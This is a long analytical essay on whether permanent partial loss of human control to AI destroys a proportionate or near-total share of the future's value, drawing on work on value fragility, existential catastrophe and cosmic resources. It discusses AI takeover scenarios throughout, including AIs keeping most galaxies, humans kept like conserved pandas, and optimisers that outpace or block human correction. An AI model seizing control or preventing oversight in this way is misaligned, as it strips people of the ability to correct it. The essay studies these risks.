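# Whether partial loss of control over the future means proportionate or near-total loss of value

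## What it means to lose part of control over the future

If AI systems become far more capable than people, humanity may survive but never again decide most of what happens. Partial loss of control is a permanent state in which humans decide some, but not all, of what happens. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how bad this would be. Some think it would destroy nearly all of the future's potential value, making it almost as bad as extinction. Others think the loss would be moderate, or even slight.

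Suppose that AI systems control almost all of the universe that a civilisation from Earth could ever reach, and that humans keep the Earth. Humans live there permanently in health and peace, are richer than anyone today, and govern themselves, but their decisions have no effect beyond the planet. How much has humanity lost?

Someone who values every well-used galaxy equally, and who expects the AIs to do nothing worthwhile with theirs, will conclude that almost all value is lost. Someone who expects the AIs' galaxies to hold happy and interesting lives may think little is lost, regardless of who chose those lives. Someone who cares mainly about the people alive at the time of the change will see that those people lose nothing they would ever have used and may be better off than before. And if a peaceful planet of happy people already has most of the value a future can have, the loss is small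 whatever the AIs do. The disagreement about what happens in the AIs' galaxies is factual, while the others are about value.

### A part, a vote, or a reserve

The case also hides an ambiguity, because people use the phrase "partial loss of control" for situations that differ a good deal.

In one form of partial control, humans fully control some fraction of the available resources, called the human share. In the case above, the share is one planet, but it could also be the Milky Way or a third of all the galaxies.

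Losing part of control can also mean having diluted influence, a weakened say over everything. For example, humans might have one vote in ten on a council that decides how every galaxy is used. This differs from owning a tenth of the galaxies, because an owner can do the best thing they know of in their tenth, regardless of what happens elsewhere. A voter might get their way everywhere if the other members don't much care, or nowhere if the others vote as a bloc. The council might also compromise and build the same design in every galaxy, one that only partly reflects human values. The value of that compromise depends on whether a partly right design keeps part of its value. On the view that value is fragile, it mostly does not, because a future strongly optimised for slightly wrong values is worth little. If the members can bargain, humans might trade their votes for sole control of some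 galaxies.

People could lose all influence over the future and still survive and prosper. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point about permanent human disempowerment, which it defines as the lasting loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and of any realistic means of regaining it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, gives the example of a misaligned AI that takes over and conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people conserve giant pandas, which may live in very well-run reserves but have no say in running them.

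The humans left with the Earth have full authority over their planet and no say over anything else. Whether this is a tiny share or a reserve depends mostly on whether they could keep the planet if the AIs ever wanted it, which the story leaves unclear.

### Slow is not the same as partial

The speed at which humans lose control is weak evidence of how much they end up losing, so a gradual loss is not necessarily partial.

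Sienicki and Sienicki describe how humans could be disempowered without an acute disaster. People hand consequential decisions to AI systems, and meaningful human agency erodes. The loss becomes permanent once there is no realistic way to restore that agency. They note that delegation alone doesn't cause this, since people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. But if the process does run to its end, its slowness doesn't guarantee that humans keep even a thousandth of their former influence.

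Lock-in could also come suddenly and still leave humans with, say, a third of everything. Lock-in is the point after which values, institutions or shares of resources are very unlikely ever to change. Suppose several groups, some human and some AI, rush to claim star systems within a few decades. Forethought thinks it plausible that a group holding a star system could defend it against a much richer attacker, because the distances are enormous, targets are hard to hit across light years, and defenders can put up clouds of dust and credibly threaten to destroy what the attacker wants. If so, each group would keep whatever it claimed in the rush.

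Losses of control also differ in whether humans can recover what they lose. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study of how to prepare for such events, classifies them on this basis. "Bounded" loss of control is ultimately reversible, "strict" loss cannot be remedied later, and existential catastrophe marks the border between them. "Bounded" therefore does not mean "partial" in the sense used here. For example, a settlement that gives humans a third of the galaxies forever fits neither category comfortably, because it is irreversible but far less severe than the Playbook's examples of strict loss, which include human extinction.

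Measured in galaxies, a temporary but total loss of control can do much less damage than a modest but permanent one, because delay puts little of the universe out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a paper on the physical limits of what a civilisation could affect, estimates that each year of delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. If humans had no say for a thousand years and then fully recovered control, they would lose about one part in five million, provided that nobody had used up or claimed the rest in the meantime.

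### How much there is to control

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is finite, even if the universe isn't. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, and no spacecraft can travel further than light. Ord (2021) calculates this distance as 16.5 billion light years in *The Edges of Our Universe*. About 20 billion galaxies lie within it, less than 5% of those we can now see, with between $10^{21}$ and $10^{23}$ stars. Forethought uses a figure of roughly $10^{22}$ star systems, the middle of that range. *A Map of the Universe* (Gott, Jurić et al., 2005) gives an older estimate of about $2 \times 10^{21}$ stars that our radio signals will ever pass, which is lower but still within Ord's range.

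These figures are upper limits. At a tenth of the speed of light, spacecraft could reach only a thousandth as much matter, because reachable volume is proportional to the cube of speed. The figures also assume the standard cosmological model, and Ord says that the analysis would need to be redone if the expansion of space is not accelerating.

An error of a factor of ten or even a thousand in these estimates makes little difference to the question of partial control, though. One star system in $10^{22}$ is a negligible fraction, and so is one in $10^{19}$. A human share of one part in a million sounds like almost nothing, but it would contain 20,000 galaxies, with about $10^{16}$ star systems. Much of the dispute is over whether to judge such a share by its fraction of the whole or by its absolute size.

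### Putting a number on a future

We need a scale to say that a future is "nearly worthless" or "mostly fine", and *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) provides one. Extinction has a value of 0. The best feasible future has a value of 1, where "best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, not the best that physics allows. Other futures are valued by comparison with gambles. For example, a future is worth 0.1 if it is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Futures worse than extinction have negative values. A future is worth −1 if an even chance of it or the best feasible future is exactly as good as extinction.

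A future's value on this scale depends on how it compares with gambles between the best feasible future and extinction, not on how pleasant it sounds. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of about a hundred billion people, free and wonderfully happy, living in or near the solar system. If it is worth less than 0.5, then an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction is better than having this utopia for certain. They concede that this is hard to accept, but argue that many wonderful-sounding futures do score low. Forethought reports the common-sense intuition that no future could be good enough to justify giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. Although this intuition strongly favors the utopia, it implies only that the utopia is worth at least 0.001, which is consistent with almost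 any value on the scale.

Moorhouse and MacAskill count an outcome as extinction only if the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. The score of a future in which AIs replace humanity therefore depends on what the AIs are like and what they do, and isn't automatically 0.

Some moral views have no place on this scale. The gambles yield consistent numbers only for a view that meets four conditions:

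- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.

Someone who finds it impossible to compare a world of self-governing humans with a world of blissful machines violates the first condition. Someone who thinks that no chance of gain, however close to certain, could make up for the slightest risk of losing self-government violates the third. Their views may be reasonable, but it makes no sense to ask them whether the loss is 30% or 90%. The conditions do not exclude everyone who thinks that some acts are wrong whatever their results, because a person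 can rank outcomes in a way that meets the conditions and still refuse to lie or kill to bring about the best one.

The scale from 0 to 1 is hard to apply to person-affecting views, on which an outcome is better or worse only by being better or worse for particular people. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out that it is unclear what these views imply about how bad extinction is. If painless extinction is not much worse than a vast and flourishing future, the gap between extinction at 0 and that future at 1 is small, and a fraction of it measures little that matters on those views.

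### How large a loss counts as a catastrophe

Much of the literature is about whether losing control would be an existential catastrophe. Greaves quotes the two best-known definitions of that term. For Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who brought the idea into wide use, an existential catastrophe happens if intelligent life that began on Earth dies out too early, or if its potential to develop in good ways suffers "permanent and drastic destruction". Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and by "humanity" he means something like Bostrom's Earth-originating intelligent life. Both definitions therefore concern what becomes of the future, and neither requires that humans stay in control. Since permanent disempowerment is about who decides, calling it a catastrophe is a further claim about what results.

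Everything then hangs on "drastic". Greaves herself prefers to define existential catastrophe by expected value, the average over the ways things might go, weighted by their probability: an event counts if it permanently removes a large fraction of what humanity's future was worth in expectation. With extinction at 0, her condition comes down to

$$v_{\text{before}} - v_{\text{after}} > \alpha \, v_{\text{before}}$$

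where $\alpha$ is the "large fraction". For $\alpha$ she suggests 90%, and adds that 50% would also be reasonable. She regards the vagueness as a virtue, since the ordinary concept is vague in the same way. For extinction it does no harm. For partial loss of control it leaves the verdict open over exactly the range in dispute.

A second ambiguity is what the loss is a fraction of. Suppose humans end up with a quarter of the galaxies and use them superbly, the rest come to nothing, and value is proportional to resources. If the best feasible future is worth 1, this one is worth 0.25. Measured against that best future, the loss is 75%, which is a catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% one. Greaves instead compares the outcome with what we could have expected beforehand, allowing for wars, bad government and extinction. If that expected value was 0.4, the loss is under 40% and there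 is no catastrophe at either threshold. If it was 0.2, the outcome is better than expected.

Greaves argues, I think rightly, that humanity's "potential" should not mean the best future that is still possible. Greaves's example is a global dictatorship with about a 1% chance of falling. The best possible future is as good as ever, so under this definition humanity has lost no potential, even though nearly all realistic hope is gone. The same would be true if AIs held every galaxy but might, with luck, hand them back.

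### Comparing the loss of value with the loss of control

It is more informative to drop the label and compare two fractions: how much control humans lose, and how much value goes with it. For a full say over a part, and on a linear view (twice the resources, equally well used, give twice the value), the value of the future is

$$V = s\,h + (1-s)\,a$$

$s$ is the human share, $h$ is the value the whole endowment would have if all of it were used the way humans use their share, and $a$ is the value it would have if all of it were used the way the AIs use theirs. If humans had kept everything, the future would have been worth $h$, which may be well below 1.

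If the AIs' part is worthless, so that $a = 0$, the fraction of value lost equals the fraction of resources lost. Humans who lose 90% of the resources lose 90% of the value, and the humans confined to Earth lose practically all of it.

The loss of value can also be greater than the loss of control if the AIs' part is worse than empty. For example, with $s = 0.9$, $h = 1$ and $a = -5$, humans lose a tenth of the resources and the future loses 60% of its value. The same can happen with diluted influence, where the formula doesn't apply, if a small share of the wrong values ruins the whole future.

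The loss of value can also be smaller than the loss of control. With $s = 0.1$, $h = 0.5$ and $a = 0.25$, the AIs use resources half as well as humans would have, and the future is worth 0.275 instead of 0.5, so a 90% loss of control leads to a 45% loss of value. On a bounded view, where added good things count for less and less up to a ceiling, the loss may be smaller still, even if the AIs produce nothing of value, because a tenth of the galaxies might be enough to come close to the ceiling.

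## The case that small errors in values cost almost everything

An AI that cared only about paperclips would waste every galaxy it controlled. People will try to give AIs better values than that and may come close to succeeding. On the view that value is fragile, however, a powerful AI that pursues almost the right goals can still produce almost nothing that humans value.

### A mind with one thing missing

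The best-known statement of this view is the short essay *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, claims that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals reliably and in detail. He says the system must also inherit human "metamorals", roughly the standards people use to criticise and revise their morals.

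Yudkowsky's main example is a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing over and over. Such a mind finds the best experience it can and then replays it until the end of time, across all the space it can reach. Any single replay might be wonderful, but he thinks a universe of replays is worth next to nothing.

Yudkowsky gives two more cases. A mind might want the feelings that people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything real. It would feel that it had made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without having done any of these things. Or a mind might value real achievements but not experience, and make discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. He admits that he doesn't know whether an optimiser without experience is possible.

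He concludes from these cases that losing any one of several dimensions of value would leave the future worthless, though he allows that omitting some others would do less damage.

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligent mind with slightly wrong values would not correct them, because by its own standards it has made no mistake. An efficient maximiser explores only as long as exploring helps it find better options, then keeps repeating the best one it has found. Humans value novelty for its own sake because evolution turned things that once helped our ancestors reproduce into things that people want unconditionally. A mind that never had this taste would have no reason to acquire it.

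Yudkowsky would welcome a future that isn't full of humans, such as a galactic civilisation of beings he could never understand, with pleasures he could not share. But he regards that civilisation as what success would look like, because some humans value delight in strange forms of life and most possible minds would not.

The essay's examples make it plausible that certain omissions from an AI's values would be disastrous, but they give little reason to expect an actual AI to have one of them. Yudkowsky says that the full defence would include about three quarters of his earlier posts.

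### How similar values come apart

People with different values often want the same things in practice, and the three main theories of wellbeing are a good example. According to hedonism, a life goes well if it feels good. According to objective-list theories, knowledge, friendship and beauty also count. According to preference theories, a life goes well if people get what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these theories lead to much the same advice today, since money, education and health usually help on all three.

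A very advanced civilisation would have options that nobody has now, and these could expose an existing disagreement between theories of value that no earlier choice had brought out. For example, it could fill the galaxies with "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss who know nothing, have no friends and never choose anything. A hedonist might think this close to ideal, but on an objective-list theory it loses almost everything of value.

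Among ordinary options, the things people value tend to go together, so a choice that does well by one set of values usually does well by a similar set. A more capable agent searches more options, including extreme ones, and finds some that do far better by its own values. These extreme options usually do so by taking resources from everything the agent values less or not at all, and the agent takes more the harder it optimises.

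*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case with two goods, $a$ and $b$. Humans value a future at $2a + b$, while the AI values it at $a + 2b$. Both want more of each good, so they agree about any change that increases one without reducing the other. But if there are 100 units of resources, and each makes one unit of either good, the AI spends them all on $b$. Humans get a future worth 100 to them, when they could have had one worth 200.

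The size of the loss depends on which combinations of goods are feasible. If each good gets harder to make as its quantity grows, so that the feasible combinations satisfy $a^2 + b^2 \le 100^2$, the AI makes about 45 units of $a$ and 89 of $b$. Humans value that at about 179, out of a possible 224, so the loss falls from 50% to 20%.

Confusing which of two goods matters twice as much as the other is a fairly serious error, but it does not come close to destroying all the value in either version. Nearly all the value is lost only if something humans care about falls almost to nothing and its absence spoils the rest.

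The loss also depends on how strongly the AI optimises. Cross and colleagues describe an AI that controls two railway switches. Humans rate the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the one that causes a crash, 0. The AI gives the first three the same ratings but rates the crash at 1. If it picks the setting it rates highest, the trains crash. If it picks at random between the two it rates highest, the average result is worth 0.45 to humans, which is slightly worse than choosing at random among all four but far better than a certain crash. A system that chooses at random from some top fraction of its options is called a quantilizer. Cross and colleagues recommend research into such designs because their theorems concern agents whose optimising power grows without limit.

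### What the formal models prove

Yudkowsky argued from examples. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which a robot's objective leaves out some of what a human cares about.

The world in this model has $L$ attributes, and the human's utility $U$ rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot's objective depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until that objective is as high as possible.

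If the world settles into a fixed state, every attribute missing from the robot's objective ends up at its minimum. While a missing attribute is above its minimum, the robot can lower it a little and use the freed resources for something in its objective, so the world has not yet settled. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this need not be bad, as the minimum might be tolerable.

Their main theorem states when it is bad. Write $C(s) \le 0$ for the condition that a state $s$ is feasible. The theorem requires that

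$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact, meaning closed and bounded, for every level of utility $u$. Roughly, if anyone pushes the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. Then, whatever level of utility one names, the robot eventually drives the human's utility to that level or below, provided that at least one missing attribute can fall far enough. This holds however the robot optimises and whichever attributes the designers chose to include.

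The condition about how far an attribute can fall matters a great deal, because unlimited loss requires an attribute that can keep falling while the robot keeps gaining from the fall. The paper's own example has no such attribute. A recommendation system affects advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and wellbeing is extremely hard. The designers choose to have the system maximise only revenue and engagement quality. It ends up with about 7.1 for each of them and 0 for the other two, a total of about 14.1. The best possible total is 20, with 5 for each attribute, so the system keeps 71% of the value while ignoring half of the attributes. It loses no more than that because it gains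 nothing by pushing diversity below zero, and because the attributes are added together, so high revenue can make up for a lack of diversity.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two remedies. The robot could leave the attributes missing from its objective exactly as they were, or the human could keep updating the objective as the world changes. Under some further assumptions, doing both leads to the best possible state. But updating works only if the robot doesn't change the world faster than people can react and doesn't stop them from intervening, so it wouldn't work after a permanent loss of control.

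According to Cross and colleagues, the philosopher Sven Neth objected in 2026 that the model covers too few kinds of imperfect objective, because an objective might take account of every attribute and still be simpler than human values. Cross and colleagues therefore study AIs whose objectives favor more of everything humans want more of, and differ from human values only in how they trade one thing off against another.

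Even an AI that values everything humans value can go badly wrong if it weighs those things differently. In some outcomes, nobody could increase one valued thing without reducing another. If humans would hate any one of these outcomes, then some set of values rewards everything humans reward yet ranks that outcome first. For example, an AI that runs a restaurant might care about both the number of meals and how satisfied the customers are. Depending on how it weighs the two, it may serve as many meals as possible, all of them terrible.

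Cross and colleagues also prove a bleaker result about testing. They consider a test that an AI passes only if its ratings match human ratings, within a tiny margin, in all but a tiny fraction of possible states. However strict the test, some value function passes it and still gives its highest rating to the state that humans rate lowest. One such function is the human function with a few adjustments and an extremely thin spike added at the worst state, which a strong enough optimiser will find.

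This proves only that such value functions exist, not that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this: they call the spiked function unnatural and expect most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the probability of disaster would require knowing which value functions training tends to produce, and their model does not determine this.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an error that could arise more naturally. An agent can stay at an intermediate goal or go on to its final goal, which brings a large reward but then leaves it in an ordinary state for a long time. The intermediate goal is useful only as a step towards the final one. But if the designers attach even a small reward to it, say a twentieth of the final reward for each period spent there, the agent earns more on average by staying there forever.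 Someone who comes to enjoy saving for retirement and so never retires makes a similar mistake. Yudkowsky thinks evolution produced human values by a similar confusion of means with ends, so this kind of error shouldn't surprise him.

### From fragile value to a forecast

Even if value is fragile, whether an AI with nearly human values would waste the future depends on how minds change when they reflect and how hard real agents optimise.

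A pessimist about AIs with nearly human values has to believe both that value is fragile and that the differences in values will last. If people and AIs with slightly different values tend to reach the same conclusions given enough time and information to think, an AI that started out slightly wrong would correct itself, however fragile value was. This helps only if the AI reflects, acts on what it concludes, and doesn't lock in its first values. If similar minds never converge but value is robust, their lasting disagreements destroy little value.

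The pessimist also has to believe that real agents with advanced technology will optimise hard enough for small differences in values to matter. The paperclip example can mislead here, because making paperclips is so far from human values that even a half-hearted effort produces almost nothing of value to humans. An AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, but has slightly distorted ideas of all three, might behave well as long as it chooses among familiar options. Nobody knows how far it would have to search beyond them before its distorted ideas led to terrible outcomes.

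Real AIs might also want many things, some of which concern how they act rather than what results. They might get 99% of what they want from a few star systems. But if an AI has even one minor goal that more resources always serve better, that goal will tend to determine what happens to most of the galaxies, because its other goals require so few of them.

If the three claims are independent and each is 70% likely, the chance that all three are true is about 34%. That is high enough to worry about, but far from certain. The same reasoning applies to differences in values between humans.

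### Multiplying instead of adding

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a simple model of how a single flaw could spoil an otherwise excellent future. They treat a future's value as the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each between 0 and 1. A future of happy, free clones scores well on the first two but badly on diversity, which makes the product low. They compare this to a person who has chronic pain or depression but otherwise has everything, and whose wellbeing may be closer to average than to that of the best lives.

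Suppose there are five factors, each varies independently of the others, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Then the average value of a future is

$$E[V] = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 0.03$$

although the average factor is 0.5. Three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, and even the future at the 99.9th percentile is worth only about 0.48. Half of all futures are worth less than 0.01.

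Small shortfalls also compound quickly when many factors are multiplied together. Twenty factors that each score 0.9 average 0.9, but their product is about 0.12. So two people could agree on every fact about a future, and agree that it is 90% right in every respect, yet the one who averages the factors would think it nearly ideal while the one who multiplies them would think most of its value had been lost.

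The low scores also depend on the factors being independent. The factors might instead rise and fall together, since a civilisation wise enough to treat digital minds well might also keep its cultures diverse and avoid creating needless suffering. At the extreme, all five factors are always equal. The table shows how much this affects the scores.

| Five factors, each uniform between 0 and 1 | Average value | Chance of a value above 0.5 |
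|---|---|---|
| Independent, multiplied | 0.03 | 0.08% |
| Always equal, multiplied | 0.17 | 13% |
| Independent, averaged | 0.5 | 50% |

If the factors always move together, a future worth more than half of the maximum is over a hundred times more likely than if they are independent. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, since wisdom about one question helps with some others but doesn't guarantee getting them right.

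The number of factors matters as much, and nobody knows what it is. Each additional independent factor halves the average, so with ten factors the average future would be worth less than 0.001. It isn't even clear how to count them. Happiness and freedom from suffering might be one factor or two, and counting them as two would halve the average.

Multiplying also assumes that nothing can make up for a very low score. This assumption fits some values better than others. A universe with no conscious beings seems worthless however much knowledge its machines collect. But many people would think a universe of free, loving and happy people was still very good even if everyone in it lived much the same way. Someone who agrees should accept that a surplus of one good can make up for a shortage of another, at least partly.

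The model can't represent futures worse than extinction, because a product of numbers between 0 and 1 is never negative. Even a galaxy full of suffering could score no lower than 0. Allowing negative factors wouldn't help, since two of them multiply to a positive number, and a future with two terrible features would be scored as good.

Finally, AIs with imperfect values may not leave the neglected factors to chance. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how the future would go without a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcomes, and a random score is a reasonable guess for that question. But in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an optimiser drives a neglected attribute to its minimum if that attribute competes for resources. Diversity's score will therefore be close to 0 if it gets in the way of what the AIs want, though it may score reasonably well if it doesn't.

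### Missing parts and small distortions

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that small differences in goals would be catastrophic. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022; x-risk is short for existential risk), she observes that Yudkowsky's examples all remove a whole component of human values, so they are little evidence of what happens if every component is present but slightly off. She compares values to faces. A face without a nose doesn't look normal, so one could call faces fragile, yet AI systems that learn to generate faces almost never leave out the nose, and their mistakes are mostly too small to notice.

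This argument has considerable merit, but the size of the loss depends on the kind of error. Suppose the value of a future is $\sqrt{ab}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the amounts of two goods that humans need and neither good can replace the other. Suppose also that there are 100 units of resources, each of which can make one unit of either good. Humans would split the resources equally and get a value of 50. An AI whose values leave out $b$ would make none of it, and the value would be 0. But an AI that slightly overrates $a$, and maximises $a^{0.6}b^{0.4}$, would make 60 units of $a$ and 40 of $b$, for a value of about 49, a loss of only 2%. When two goods depend on each other in this way, omitting one loses all the value, but slightly misjudging their relative importance loses very little.

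However, the AI's objective also has to reflect how the goods depend on each other. If it keeps the same weights but adds the goods, the AI maximises $0.6a + 0.4b$, puts all its resources into $a$, and the value is 0 again. An AI's objective could therefore include everything humans care about, with nearly the right weights, and still lead it to destroy all the value by treating one good as a substitute for another. Whether an error is "small" depends on which part of the values it affects, and Grace's comparison doesn't show which errors training would produce.

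Another weakness of the comparison is that a face generator produces typical faces, like those in its training data, rather than searching for the most face-like image possible. When researchers search for the image that an image-recognition system scores highest, they often get a pattern that no person would recognise. So Grace's point is stronger for AIs that act roughly as good people would than for AIs that learn a score for outcomes and then push it as high as they can.

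Grace also argues that "human values" cover a range, not a single point that an AI must hit. People would probably still disagree after much reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on chance details of how they reflected. If an AI's values fall somewhere within this range, it should choose a future no worse, on average, than another human would. This is a strong reply to anyone who would gladly hand the future to another person but not to a slightly wrong AI. It is weaker against someone who thinks that most other people's ideal futures would also be nearly worthless. Grace acknowledges that the loss could still be large in that case, though she doubts that the case is likely.

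Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answer Grace point by point. They contend that earlier work deals with some of her objections and that a slight change to the argument for existential risk removes the others. They also think that current methods for aligning AIs with human values are probably not good enough to prevent a catastrophe. If they are right about the methods, the errors in an AI's values may not be small, in which case Grace's claim about small errors would be true but not very reassuring.

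### Knowing what people value

A more recent objection is that Yudkowsky's worry about missing components is out of date, because language models, AI systems that learn from enormous quantities of human writing, already understand human values well. These models can explain why endless repetition would be dull, and why feeling that one has made a discovery is no substitute for making one. They would be unlikely to leave boredom out of a description of a good life.

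The usual answer is that an agent can understand a value without caring about it. A con artist understands what his victims want and uses that knowledge against them. An AI whose goal was to make paperclips could likewise describe human morality perfectly and treat it only as a fact about humans. Yudkowsky's claim was about which values an agent acts on, so an AI's ability to describe human values does not refute it.

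This answer is correct, but the objection still weakens the case for fragility. One reason to expect missing values was that programmers would have to write down everything people care about, and would forget something. They no longer need such a list, because they can try to make an AI act on the understanding of human values it has already acquired. Current training makes some attempt at this. Cross and colleagues describe how people rank a system's responses, which gives the system a partial encoding of what they value. Values are now much less likely to be left out through ignorance alone than it seemed in 2009.

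The remaining danger is in extreme outcomes. If an AI's goal is to bring about whatever scores highest under its learned concept of value, a powerful AI will look for outcomes unlike any that people have ranked or written about. The concept has been checked least on those outcomes, and an error like the thin spike would matter most there. How often and how badly learned concepts go wrong in this way is an empirical question that can't be settled with people's rankings of ordinary responses.

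### A weakened say or a share of one's own

The fragility of value is a serious threat to humans whose influence is diluted. Humans and AIs might agree on one plan for the entire universe that maximises a weighted sum of what each side wants, with a tenth of the weight for humans. If resources can produce either human goods or AI goods at a constant rate, the best plan by this measure produces only AI goods, and humans get nothing. If both kinds of goods get harder to make in larger quantities, as in the curved version of the earlier example, humans get about 11% of what they could have had.

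Humans who fully control a tenth of the resources don't face this problem. In the formula $V = s\,h + (1-s)\,a$, fragility is a reason to think that $a$, which measures how well the AIs use resources, is close to 0, but it is no reason to lower $s\,h$, the value of what humans do with their share. This holds only if humans control how their share is used. If they leave it to AIs whose values are slightly wrong, and can't correct them, they may lose its value even though they still own it.

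## The case that a small share of the universe is a small share of value

Humans who fully control a part of the universe, and use it superbly, can still lose nearly all of the future's value if their part is small enough. The argument for this requires a very large universe and the principle that good lives far away count as much as good lives nearby. It doesn't require AIs with slightly wrong values.

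### Lives that nobody lives

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost for each second we delay using the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own. The supercluster has about $10^{13}$ stars. If computers powered by one star can do $10^{42}$ operations per second, and simulating a human mind takes $10^{17}$, each star could support $10^{25}$ minds and the supercluster $10^{38}$. If each life lasts a century, every second of delay means about $10^{29}$ potential lives lost. For readers who doubt that a simulated mind is a person, the paper's lower estimate of ten billion biological humans per star still gives more than ten trillion lives lost per second.

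Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to be a reason for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of their resources, while never expanding wastes all of them. He calculates that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. Using Ord's later estimate that each year of delay loses one part in five billion, the figure would be about 50 million years.

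Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the value lost when expansion into space is delayed. According to a glossary entry on the term, later writers typically use it to mean the value lost when expansion fails or goes wrong. Partial loss of control fits the later meaning, since expansion may go ahead on time with humans directing only part of it.

The argument doesn't require utilitarianism. One can value friendship, noble character and beauty instead of pleasure, as long as a person's good life doesn't count for less because many others exist or because it comes later. Bostrom adds that only a significant part of what one values has to work this way, even if another part, such as diversity, grows more slowly as the population increases.

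If value is proportional to resources, permanently losing 1% of the reachable galaxies would be exactly as bad as adding a 1% risk of human extinction. That 1% is 200 million galaxies, with room for a vast number of lives, but the size of the loss alone does not make it near-total. Anyone who would accept the added extinction risk for a good enough reason should be prepared to accept the loss of the galaxies too.

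### One galaxy in 20 billion

On a linear view, each parcel of the future's resources adds its own value regardless of what the others contain, so using only a small fraction of the resources well achieves only a small fraction of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of an ideal society that fills the Milky Way and goes no further. It would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, assuming that nobody used the other galaxies for anything extremely good.

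The linear view, on which a happy life adds the same value however many similar lives exist, is appealing largely because the alternatives can seem odd. If a happy life is worth creating, it's hard to see why it should be worth less because similar lives exist a billion light years away, unknown to anyone involved.

The fraction of possible value that a society achieves does depend on facts outside that society. Before astronomers established in the 1920s that other galaxies exist, someone with a linear view would have given a perfect Milky Way a score of 1. The discovery showed that far more had been possible, which lowers the score without making any life in that society worse, because on a linear view a missed opportunity counts in full even if nobody notices it.

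### Comfortable and nearly worthless

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, shares this view of the stakes. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), he argues that AIs will probably leave humanity alive and comfortable while keeping almost the entire universe for themselves.

He first argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have ample technology and administrative skill, so it would need to conserve only matter and energy. It could run an excellent human society on a tiny share of these. It would also have no use for humans, and so no reason to mistreat them. Farm animals suffer because people profit from the processes that hurt them, but a superintelligence could get anything humans might provide in another way, using fewer resources.

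Humans would therefore need only a little goodwill from the AIs to survive. Nesov compares it to the goodwill that would lead people to save a civilisation of intelligent octopuses from extinction if doing so were safe and took very few resources. AIs might acquire this much from training on human writing, and it would last if they kept their values stable as they built their successors. But AIs with so little goodwill would not give up galaxies they wanted.

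Nesov thinks that humans would lose a great deal in this future, however pleasant it was. With enough resources, people alive today could in principle grow into minds that use the matter of an entire star, but not if all of humanity has to fit on what he calls a metaphorical server rack. Resources also limit how long a civilisation can last once the stars have burned out. He counts any later minds that humans would endorse on reflection as humanity's future, whether or not they are biological.

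In comments dated 22 September 2025, Nesov put the chance of permanent disempowerment or extinction at 90–95%, and at more than 95% if someone builds superintelligence by 2050. He put extinction alone at 10–30%, which leaves roughly 60–85% for humans surviving but permanently disempowered. His breakdown in the discussion below his essay was slightly different. He gave perhaps 2% to humans capturing a significant part of the universe, 20% to extinction, and 1% to futures warped against what humans would want, leaving 77% for comfortable disempowerment.

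These are one person's judgements, not results derived from a model. A commenter on the essay objected that the outcome requires AIs to value humans within a narrow range, because AIs that valued them slightly less would let them die, and AIs that valued them slightly more would share real power. Another pointed out that a billionaire could easily give you a few dollars but doesn't. Nesov replied that humanity as a whole is much more prominent than one person among billions who could use the money. His reply makes survival more plausible, but it gives little indication of how much AIs with some goodwill would hand over, which matters far more on a linear view.

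Suppose humans get half of all galaxies on average in Nesov's 2% and a single galaxy in his 77%, and the AIs' galaxies are worthless. Then the 2% adds 0.01 to the future's expected value, while the 77% adds about 0.00000000004. So whether disempowered humans live happily or die out makes practically no difference to the total. Many people will find this so hard to believe that they take it as evidence against the linear view.

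### Losing in proportion

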